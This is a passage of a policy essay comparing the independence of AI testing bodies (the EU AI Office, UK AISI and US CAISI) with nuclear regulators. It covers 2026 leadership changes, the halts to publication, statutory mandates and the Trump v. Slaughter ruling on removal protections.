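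The EU AI Office has the most legal power of the eight and little formal independence. The AI Act defines it as a function of the Commission, which directs, funds and can reorganise it. The Commission would keep the enforcement duties whatever happened to the Office. When the Office opened in 2024, it had units for AI research and innovation as well as for regulation and AI safety. The Commission's members swear to act independently of national governments, which distances the Office from a French or German minister who wants to protect a national company, but not from the Commission's own industrial policy.

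The EU asks somewhat more of its member states. Article 70 of the AI Act requires each country to name authorities to apply the Act, give them enough money, equipment and skilled staff, and ensure that they exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This duty is weaker than the one in EU data protection law, which requires the authorities that enforce it to act with "complete independence" and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Article 70 contains no such ban, so a government can give the job to an office in its economics ministry as long as the office decides cases fairly. The duty also does not cover the AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under the looser rule. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that splitting enforcement between the AI Office, the Commission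 and national institutions will work only if those institutions coordinate and have enough capacity, which a rule on independence does not ensure.

### Britain's promise of a statute for AISI

The British government founded AISI with a policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which presented it as a permanent institution but not a regulator, with no responsibility for decisions to release a model. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had two other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Under the paper, those jobs stayed in DSIT as policy functions when the research team became the institute. This separation was useful because the testers no longer had to promote AI themselves, although both sides still answered to one minister.

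In January 2025 the UK government committed to putting the institute on a statutory footing and to consulting shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The statute was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. It would have given the institute a legal existence, but probably no power to require developers to hand over a model.

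Almost two years after the promise, AISI remains an administrative unit. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give it statutory powers. The written answer from the minister Feryal Clark did not mention the institute and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 another minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied to a question about compulsory safety assessments that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI relied on voluntary cooperation.

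In July 2026, the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT on taking office and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the move in a single sentence, together with the transfer of AI strategy and public-sector adoption. On 30 November, the AISI web page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT.

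The move took AISI out of a technology ministry but did not separate it from the promotion of AI. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who had been the Prime Minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer, would be vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce. Narayan, now AI minister, divides his post between the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to Raconteur, those two departments also share the governance of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies. If AISI found a serious fault in the model of a company that the fund had backed, it would be reporting the fault to a department that helps govern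 the fund.

Being close to the Prime Minister has helped AISI too. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham in late November on the growing risks from AI systems that could improve themselves without human direction, and that he asked them to publish the letter. Few regulators reach a head of government so quickly. But AISI published the letter at the Prime Minister's request, so the episode is weak evidence of actual independence. Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the MPs' committee was then called, complained that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date in a parliamentary recess.

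A statute would not have kept AISI in DSIT, because ministers can move statutory functions between departments by order. But it could have ensured that the institute's duties and a right to publish moved with it. A statute would also be of limited use in securing access to models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company could then delay selling there or not sell there at all.

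### Whether to move CAISI out of NIST

US law has a similar gap. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, and nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding slightly. It would also commission a study of whether CAISI should move to another office in the Commerce Department or become a standalone agency there, and whether it needs more authority and money. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, where it would license private auditors of AI models.

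Some lawmakers have discussed moving the body out of Commerce to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Transformer reports that their main reason is a conflict of mission, since Commerce exists to create the conditions for economic growth, which could put it at odds with a body whose priority is safety. Congress accepted the same argument against the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It is a good argument for leaving Commerce, but the other departments have conflicts of their own.

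The Department of Energy has the best technical case for housing CAISI. Its national security resources include laboratories that can handle classified work on weapons, which CAISI's staff would need to test whether a model helps someone build a weapon. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, which gives it useful knowledge of the technology and a reason to keep the companies happy. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy.

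The defence department understands military uses, but it is also a customer for AI models, with urgent needs and broad powers to classify a finding that a model is unreliable. The State Department has a weaker conflict of interest. Its diplomats would help CAISI work with foreign institutes, but it has few engineers and no tradition of running laboratories, so CAISI could lose the scientific setting that helps it recruit. NIST is a reasonable home in that respect, because its staff specialise in measurement. Companies are also used to working with them because NIST issues no fines.

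The relocation matters less than the part of the bill that would write CAISI's role into law. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that if the bill passed, CAISI could do similar work to what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". That is a low ambition, but an administration would find it harder to dissolve a CAISI established in law. A clause protecting its reports from political editing would help in any of the departments under discussion. Of the options in the study, a standalone agency inside Commerce would disrupt testing least and give CAISI its own head and budget line. The Commerce Secretary would still be above it, so it would still need that clause.

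Transformer expected no move soon, although the idea had attracted interest after the government's confused handling of Anthropic's Mythos model. Bullock thought that such legislation tends to come in short bursts after a scare. Legislators who have a clause drafted before a scare will have a better chance of getting it passed.

### Safety alone, or safety against benefit

Separation in nuclear law leaves the regulator responsible only for safety. Jack Devanney, a nuclear power advocate, argues that this was a mistake. In his account, the American, French and Japanese governments all did better when one institution was responsible for both producing power and deciding how safe it should be. The Atomic Energy Commission's plants of the late 1960s made some of the cheapest electricity ever generated. France built most of its reactors while the nominal regulator sat inside the industry ministry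 and the state utility largely set its own standards. Japan built some 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each. Devanney writes that each country then "guaranteed stagnation" by creating a safety-only regulator.

Devanney's reasoning is better than his examples. A safety-only regulator with the final say considers the harm a reactor might do but has no duty to consider the harm done by the coal plant that runs in its place. When Devanney asked Indonesian regulators to compare the two, one said that coal's problems were not his concern. Such an official can keep asking for one more precaution, because each one reduces the risk a little and he never has to consider the downsides.

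President Trump made a similar charge in a May 2025 executive order on reforming the NRC. According to the order, the government authorised 133 since-completed reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have begun commercial operation.

The numbers are right, but they do not show that the NRC's mandate was the cause. American utilities cancelled orders in the 1970s because electricity demand grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Construction costs had already begun to climb under the Atomic Energy Commission. The two reactors in the order, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and started up in 2023 and 2024, after years of construction trouble and the bankruptcy of their designer, Westinghouse. The NRC also licensed new reactors at Fermi in Michigan, North Anna in Virginia and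 Turkey Point in Florida that their owners never built. The criticism is still partly right, because a regulator can deter companies from proposing projects, and strict requirements add to the cost of every design. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because no one can observe what the American industry would have built under a less strict regulator.

The foreign examples are weaker. Devanney himself notes that France made its regulator fully independent only in 2006, when the country had nearly finished replacing fossil fuels in its electricity supply, so the change cannot explain why the building boom ended. In Japan, NISA failed to act on the tsunami risk while it belonged to the industry ministry. After the meltdowns, Japan shut down all its reactors, and most have not restarted. Devanney says the worst result of too little safety is that the public rejects the technology and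 loses its benefits. Japan came close to that under the combined arrangement he prefers.

Congress has still moved part of the way towards him. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement, adopted in early 2025, keeps the protection of public health and safety and adds that the NRC does this by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. The executive order a few months later went further and required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. It is too early to tell whether these changes will produce more reactors or weaker reviews. The duty to be efficient is hard to object to, but the word "enabling" is more worrying because it encourages the agency, and the politicians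 who fund it, to judge its work by the number of reactors deployed.

Three possible mandates are easier to compare in symbols. Let *H* be the expected harm from a technology and *B* its benefit.

- Safety alone, read literally: make *H* as small as possible, whatever happens to *B*.
- One agency that weighs both, as Devanney proposes: make *B* − *H* as large as possible.
- A threshold: require *H* to stay below a limit *h*, and demand more only where the reduction in harm is worth its cost.

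The NRC has long worked much more like the threshold than its critics acknowledge. The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the agency must secure regardless of cost. Under its backfitting rule, in force in its present form since 1988, the NRC can impose most further requirements on an existing plant only if they bring a substantial gain in safety that justifies the expense. So for plants that already have a licence, the law forbids the endless extra precautions that Devanney fears, at least on paper.

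The threshold also suits AI better than having a single agency weigh everything. Economists can estimate AI's benefits. The MPs' committee, for example, used OECD figures to calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output. Nobody has a credible figure for the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for the same reasons that AI regulators cannot copy core damage frequency. An agency told to maximise benefits minus expected harm would be subtracting a guess from a published estimate, and its staff would find the published estimate much easier to defend to a minister. With a threshold, someone still has to choose *h* without good numbers. But a legislature can limit what a model may do, for example by prohibiting it from giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, without estimating how often a disaster would follow.

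The committee proposes dividing the work along these lines. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the result, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. That answers the fairest part of Devanney's complaint, because an elected politician would weigh the benefits when publicly setting the general limit, instead of an inspector doing so privately for a particular company.

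Devanney's objection barely applies to AISI and CAISI as they are now, because it concerns a regulator with the final say, and neither institute can block anything. A pure safety mandate for a testing institute does the economy little harm, since its worst mistake is an overly pessimistic report that a government may ignore.

Some British politicians have nonetheless worried about too much caution. In 2024 a House of Lords committee found that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more for opportunity, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture by a few large companies, so it evidently thought that excessive caution and capture could both be problems. Ministers prefer to deny that safety and adoption conflict. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan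 complained that people too often see a trade-off between them. The two often support each other, since people avoid products they distrust, but a minister who believes that they always do has little reason to protect a body that might disagree.

A mandate can also be broader than safety without being promotional. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new American agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. None of these duties involves promoting AI, but they can still conflict. For example, costly safety tests may drive out small companies whose competition the agency is meant to encourage. Unless Congress states which duty comes first, the agency's leaders will decide case by case.

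### Wording an AI mandate could borrow

AISI's founding paper gives the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, which is clear and unrelated to selling AI. The paper also says that safer AI will "pave the way for increased adoption", presumably to reassure the Treasury. Even a short phrase like this, if it were in a statute, could help a minister press the institute not to publish discouraging findings.

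A statute for an AI body could take its main clauses from nuclear law and leave out the parts that caused trouble:

> The body must assess whether advanced AI models endanger the public and report what it finds. It has no duty to promote the development, sale or use of AI. The minister must set the level of protection that developers must provide and lay it before the legislature. A regulator must enforce that level regardless of cost to the developer, and may require more only if it publishes an estimate showing that the gain in safety justifies the expense. The regulator must decide each case within a published time limit, but a model is not approved just because the limit passes without a decision. No minister may direct the body's findings about a particular model or company, or the timing of those findings. The minister must put any general direction in writing and publish it.

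The first clause follows the 1974 split of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The rule on cost comes from the NRC's adequate protection standard and its backfitting rule. The time limit comes from the recent NRC reforms, with a safeguard against companies that stall until it expires. The ban on directions about particular cases follows the UK's Energy Act 2013. A government that wants only a testing institute can drop the two middle clauses and keep the others.

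The hardest part of the mandate to write is what developers must protect the public from, and to what level. Congress never defined "adequate protection", and the NRC and the courts spent decades giving it meaning through individual cases. An AI regulator would have fewer cases to learn from and less time. The legislature should therefore name at least a few unacceptable outcomes in the statute and require the minister to review the list every year.

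## How a lack of protection shows: the US AI testing centre in 2026

CAISI has no statute of its own, and the consequences were visible in 2026. Between April and November it lost two directors, one of its web pages, much of its freedom to publish and part of its chain of command. Its parent department also restricted an American company's models with little input from CAISI.

Official letters, government web pages and statements from Commerce Department spokespeople establish most of these events. Accounts of the motives and of who gave the orders come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. These officials may well be right, but the administration was divided over AI, and unnamed sources are often on one side of the dispute.

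### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. On 23 April the department named Chris Fall as director instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's statement, an official's thanks to Burns, and the explanation that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

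The claim that the White House forced Burns out comes from the Washington Post's anonymous sources. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes the Post's account, in which Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. MeriTalk, a trade publication, also cites the Post in reporting that the White House acted once it realised where he had worked.

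Mitchell's sources contradicted the Post, saying that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked Fall. The difference matters legally because a rule against dismissal protects an official who is already in office, so it might not have protected a candidate whom the department had not finished appointing.

There was also a legitimate reason to worry about Burns, because he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. A cooling-off rule addresses that conflict by keeping new officials off matters involving a former employer for a set period. It would also have applied to his work on OpenAI, regardless of which company the White House was in dispute with.

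Fall was closer to the administration. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists his previous job as senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), and an unnamed Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The April statement had called Fall the next director without describing the appointment as temporary.

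Neither Fall nor the department has publicly explained his departure. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August to ask about it. Khanna (2026) says in one passage that Fall resigned and in another that public reporting indicates the White House ousted him. The Axios report he cites supports only the claim that Fall resigned.

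Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, took over as acting head of CAISI while running NIST. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. The post was still unfilled almost sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### A missing page and an order to stop publishing

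On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. It also said that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Six days later the announcement was gone, and its link led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, as Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions.

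This is among the best documented and least damaging of the year's events. Copies of the text survive, and two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer in July that its testing of frontier models was continuing. But people outside the government cannot tell whether someone made a mistake, a company objected to the wording, or the agreements had changed.

The halt to publication did more harm. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, from unnamed sources,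 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect.

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Journal's account, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It also reports that some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, which neither confirms nor denies the instruction.

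Congress began asking about it within weeks. The first complaint came from a senator in the president's own party, the Republican Ted Budd, who wrote on 26 June to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential for judging threats to national security, but asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

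CAISI was still publishing some assessments in July 2026, so reports that it stopped publishing are too sweeping. One covered GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Another, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was published jointly with UK AISI on 23 July and covered a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

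Both of these reports are evaluations of Chinese models. In late 2024, under its first name, the centre and its British counterpart jointly published evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a nuclear regulator could publish criticism only of foreign reactors, it could still employ good engineers, but people living near a domestic plant could not take its silence as evidence that the plant was safe.

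Even CAISI's work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether those models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna, drawing on press reports, complained in his letter that the latest evaluations leave out this question. He asked Lutnick to justify by 1 September the publication halt, the deleted page and the changes of director.

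The government had a plausible reason for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone misuse it. Nuclear regulators withhold security details too. But the Kimi K3 assessment shows that CAISI could publish safely and quickly when its superiors allowed it. The assessment gives success rates and a verdict on the safeguards without explaining how to carry out an attack. The two institutes published it a week after the model's release, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights.

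### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but did not say what it was. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards.

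The two sides then negotiated in private for eighteen days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. These dates come from a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that five Democrats sent to Lutnick and other officials on 3 August.

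CAISI's part in these decisions is harder to establish. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen talks with the company. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Fall, meanwhile, was holding technical meetings in Washington. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on what followed. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, but it is on record that five senators still had to ask in August which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risk, and what CAISI's role was.

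When the NRC decides on a reactor licence, it puts its staff's safety evaluation in the public docket, and a court can overturn a decision that the record does not support. The Anthropic case left no such record. Readers of the public documents cannot tell whether CAISI found a serious fault that officials resolved too leniently or a minor one that they exaggerated.

The senators wanted clear rules mainly to keep the US competitive. They argued that companies and allies that cannot predict when Washington will switch off a model may choose a Chinese one, and noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. One share price is weak evidence, but the concern about predictability explains why companies might also want a testing body with published procedures.

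### Closer to the White House

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The list of participants named the Commerce Department but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The framework for voluntary model reviews was ready by 1 August, as the executive order required. In August, Semafor reported that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

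By mid-October the administration had renamed the centre CAISSI, short for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information. A White House official told the site that three senior staff of the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. If that is right, Cairncross already shared control of CAISI when, by the Journal's account, he helped order it to stop publishing.

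On 8 November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on how formal it is, and neither is based on a published order.

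### What nuclear-style rules would have changed

The right-hand column below is a judgment about what would probably have happened if Congress had already given the centre each protection.

| Event in 2026 | Missing safeguard | Likely effect of a nuclear-style rule |
|---|---|---|
| April: Burns loses the directorship | A fixed term, with dismissal only for stated faults | Stopped it, if he had formally taken office and the courts enforced the rule |
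| May: the testing-agreement page disappears | A public docket that the host department cannot edit | Stopped it |
| June: officials halt public reports | A right to publish, and a ban on directions about particular findings | Stopped it for unclassified findings; for classified ones, made the withholding visible |
| June: the government restricts Anthropic's models and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 | A duty to obtain and publish the centre's assessment, at once or soon after an emergency order | Made it visible; the Commerce Department would have kept its power to act |
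| July to November: Fall leaves and the post stays empty | Several commissioners with staggered terms | Did not stop the resignation, but left other commissioners in charge |
| By October: the centre gets a new name | A name and mandate in statute | Made it visible at most, since the administration already ignores the defence department's statutory name |
| October and November: staff report to White House offices | Separation in law, with every direction in writing and published | Stopped a formal reporting line; informal requests would be hard to detect |

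The easiest of these protections to adopt is a duty to put directions in writing and publish them. It would have covered the publication halt and the new reporting line, and ministers could still give orders they were willing to defend. It fails if officials telephone instead, as they presumably would for the most embarrassing requests, so it works better if the director can refuse without losing the job.

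A statute also needs someone who can enforce it. A reactor's owner or neighbours can challenge an NRC decision in court, but when a testing centre fails to publish a report, it is much less clear who has suffered an injury that a court would recognise. Fixed publication dates would help, because Congress and the press would notice a missing report even without a leak.

### The case for moving closer to power

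Some people argue that the move could help the centre, the Associated Press reports, because working nearer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

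June's events give this argument some support. Cabinet secretaries and White House staff decided what would happen to Anthropic's models, and they apparently gave little weight to CAISI's test results. Three experts working beside Kratsios and Cairncross would have a better chance of being heard before the next decision. Japan's old Nuclear Safety Commission was independent but had no power.

A law could require officials to obtain the centre's assessment without giving them command of its staff. Congress would still have to approve more money, so the White House could help mainly by asking for it. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. A permanent director and renewed reports on American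 models would be good evidence for a more hopeful view of the new arrangement. As of 8 November the centre had no permanent director, and the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing research, though the arrangement was only weeks old.

Britain's institute, UK AISI, also lacks legal powers and sits close to the head of government. It has still kept publishing, though ministers could withdraw its freedom to do so. In July it released test results for two leading open-weight models, and Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI.

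## Appointing the leaders and protecting them from dismissal

In 2026, a single decision in Washington replaced the head of CAISI. Nuclear law is meant to slow such changes, so that a politician who dislikes a regulator's decision cannot quickly choose who makes the next one. Congress gave the NRC a strong version of this protection in 1974. But since June 2026, the part that the rest depends on has probably been unconstitutional, both for the NRC and for any US AI regulator modelled on it.

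### The five parts of the nuclear package

The NRC has five commissioners with one vote each, so a president who wants a different decision has to persuade or replace three people instead of one. An outvoted commissioner can also publish their reasons for disagreeing. The chair, who runs the agency from day to day, is the weak point because the president picks the chair from among the commissioners and can pick a different one at any time.

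Each commissioner of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission serves a five-year term, and one term ends every 30 June. Fixed terms let officials leave on a known date without being dismissed, and staggering them means no election replaces the whole commission at once. But a commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the president and the Senate towards the end of the first. In 2023 President Biden nominated Jeff Baran for another term. Critics called Baran too cautious about new reactors, the Senate never voted on his nomination, and he left when his term ended. A longer, non-renewable term would remove the incentive to seek reappointment.

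No more than three of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners may belong to the same party. The cap leaves seats for people with a political motive to object when a president pressures the agency. It works best when members of different parties tend to disagree, but party is a poor predictor of disagreement about AI. For example, the first senator to complain about the halt to CAISI's reports was a Republican.

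The Senate must confirm each commissioner, so nominees have to answer questions in public about their past employers and opinions. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation. Confirmation is a useful check only if senators are willing to reject nominees from a president of their own party, and it leaves seats empty while they argue.

Finally, the 1974 act gives the commissioners for-cause protection, which means the president may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Without this rule, a president can cut a fixed term short, dismiss the members of the other party and leave a five-member commission with two members.

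### Counting the months to a new majority

Suppose a president takes office on 20 January and every commissioner serves a full term. The first seat falls vacant on 30 June, about 5 months later. The next one follows after 17 months and a third after 29 months, which gives the new president the chance to appoint a majority. For any commission with one vacancy a year:

months to a majority = months to the first vacancy + 12 × (seats needed for a majority − 1)

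For the NRC this is 5 + 12 × (3 − 1) = 29 months, plus the time the Senate takes to confirm the nominees. A resignation shortens the wait.

A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can remove all five on the first day in office, and then has to wait only for the Senate to confirm three successors. The president may not need the Senate at all if the other party holds three of the five seats. Dismissing two of those three members would leave a two-to-one majority that favours the president, and three members are a quorum at the NRC, so the majority can change in a day.

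For-cause protection delays a president's control of the commission but does not prevent it. A president who serves four years can still have a majority of appointees after 29 months, leaving 19 months of control. That is a reasonable balance for reactors, which last for decades, but the delay matters more for AI because developers may release several generations of models in 29 months.

Long terms also make it more likely that commissioners' knowledge will be out of date, which is a larger problem in AI than in nuclear regulation. A commissioner appointed to a five-year term in mid-2021 would have been chosen more than a year before ChatGPT's release and would have served until mid-2026. A commission of three people with three-year terms would bring in newer knowledge, but a president could replace its majority in 17 months. The longer terms seem better, because staff and advisers can provide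 current technical knowledge but cannot protect the commission from the president.

### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

The NRC nearly provided a real test of this count. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Democrats held three of the five seats, and Republicans held the two whose terms were due to end first, in June 2025 and June 2026. Unless a Democrat left early, the Democratic majority would have lasted the full 29 months, until 30 June 2027.

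On 13 June 2025 the president dismissed one of the three Democrats, Christopher Hanson, leaving two commissioners from each party. Trump had first appointed Hanson in 2020, Biden had made him chair in 2021, and his second term ran until 2029, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). The deputy director of presidential personnel emailed Hanson, telling him only that his position had ended with immediate effect, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Trump fires NRC commissioner* describes it. The email did not allege any of the faults for which the statute allows dismissal. Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency opened in 1975.

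The American Nuclear Society (2025), the main American association of nuclear professionals, which supports the industry, warned that removing commissioners arbitrarily creates regulatory uncertainty and could delay the expansion of nuclear power. A company that spends years on a licence application wants to know that the next president will not replace the people who approved it. AI companies could make the same argument for protecting the leaders of their regulator from dismissal.

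No public evidence shows that Hanson's dismissal changed a particular licensing decision. It more likely affected the commissioners who stayed, because they now knew that the president would ignore the statute.

The president had also tightened control without dismissing anybody. Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, subjected independent agencies' draft rules to White House review, let the White House budget office set performance standards for the agencies' heads, and made the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on agency staff.

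Executive Order 14300, signed three weeks before Hanson's dismissal, applied only to the NRC. It required the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), to balance safety concerns against nuclear energy's economic and security benefits. The State of Oklahoma's *Executive Order 14300* also lists an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors, a one-year limit on deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running, and an instruction to cut staff. The NRC complied, and the trade magazine POWER's *Executive Order 14300* records a major reorganisation in February and a 553-page proposal in July to rewrite the licensing rules.

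A president has a fair claim to influence energy policy, and some of the old rules were worth rewriting. The orders did not change the NRC's statute, so its formal independence was the same in mid-2026 as in 2024, but in practice the agency had become much less independent.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer law, and has a structure much like the NRC's. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any fault. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal without cause.

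On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled against her by six votes to three. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) holds that for-cause protection for FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers, and overrules whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it.
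2. The president cannot execute the laws alone and needs officers to help.
3. The president can answer for those officers only if free to remove them at will, a view that Roberts traces to the First Congress in 1789.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. These are executive powers, so its commissioners must be removable.

Roberts also doubted that legal protection makes agencies independent in any useful sense. He argued that an agency shielded from the president often becomes more obedient to Congress. This is a fair point about any agency that depends on Congress for its yearly budget, but it does not show that a regulator is better off when the president alone can dismiss its leaders.

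Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal except by impeachment, and that Congress and presidents had created protected commissions since 1887. She agreed that officials should answer to the president, but thought stability and impartiality were also constitutional values. Her dissent names the management of nuclear energy as its first example of work that Congress and presidents had kept at a distance from partisan politics. It later lists the NRC among dozens of commissions that are now likely to become purely executive agencies.

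She also explained that losing for-cause protection weakens the other protections, because a president can then evade a party cap by firing every member of the other party and can end a long term at any time. She pointed to the FTC, which by then had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans.

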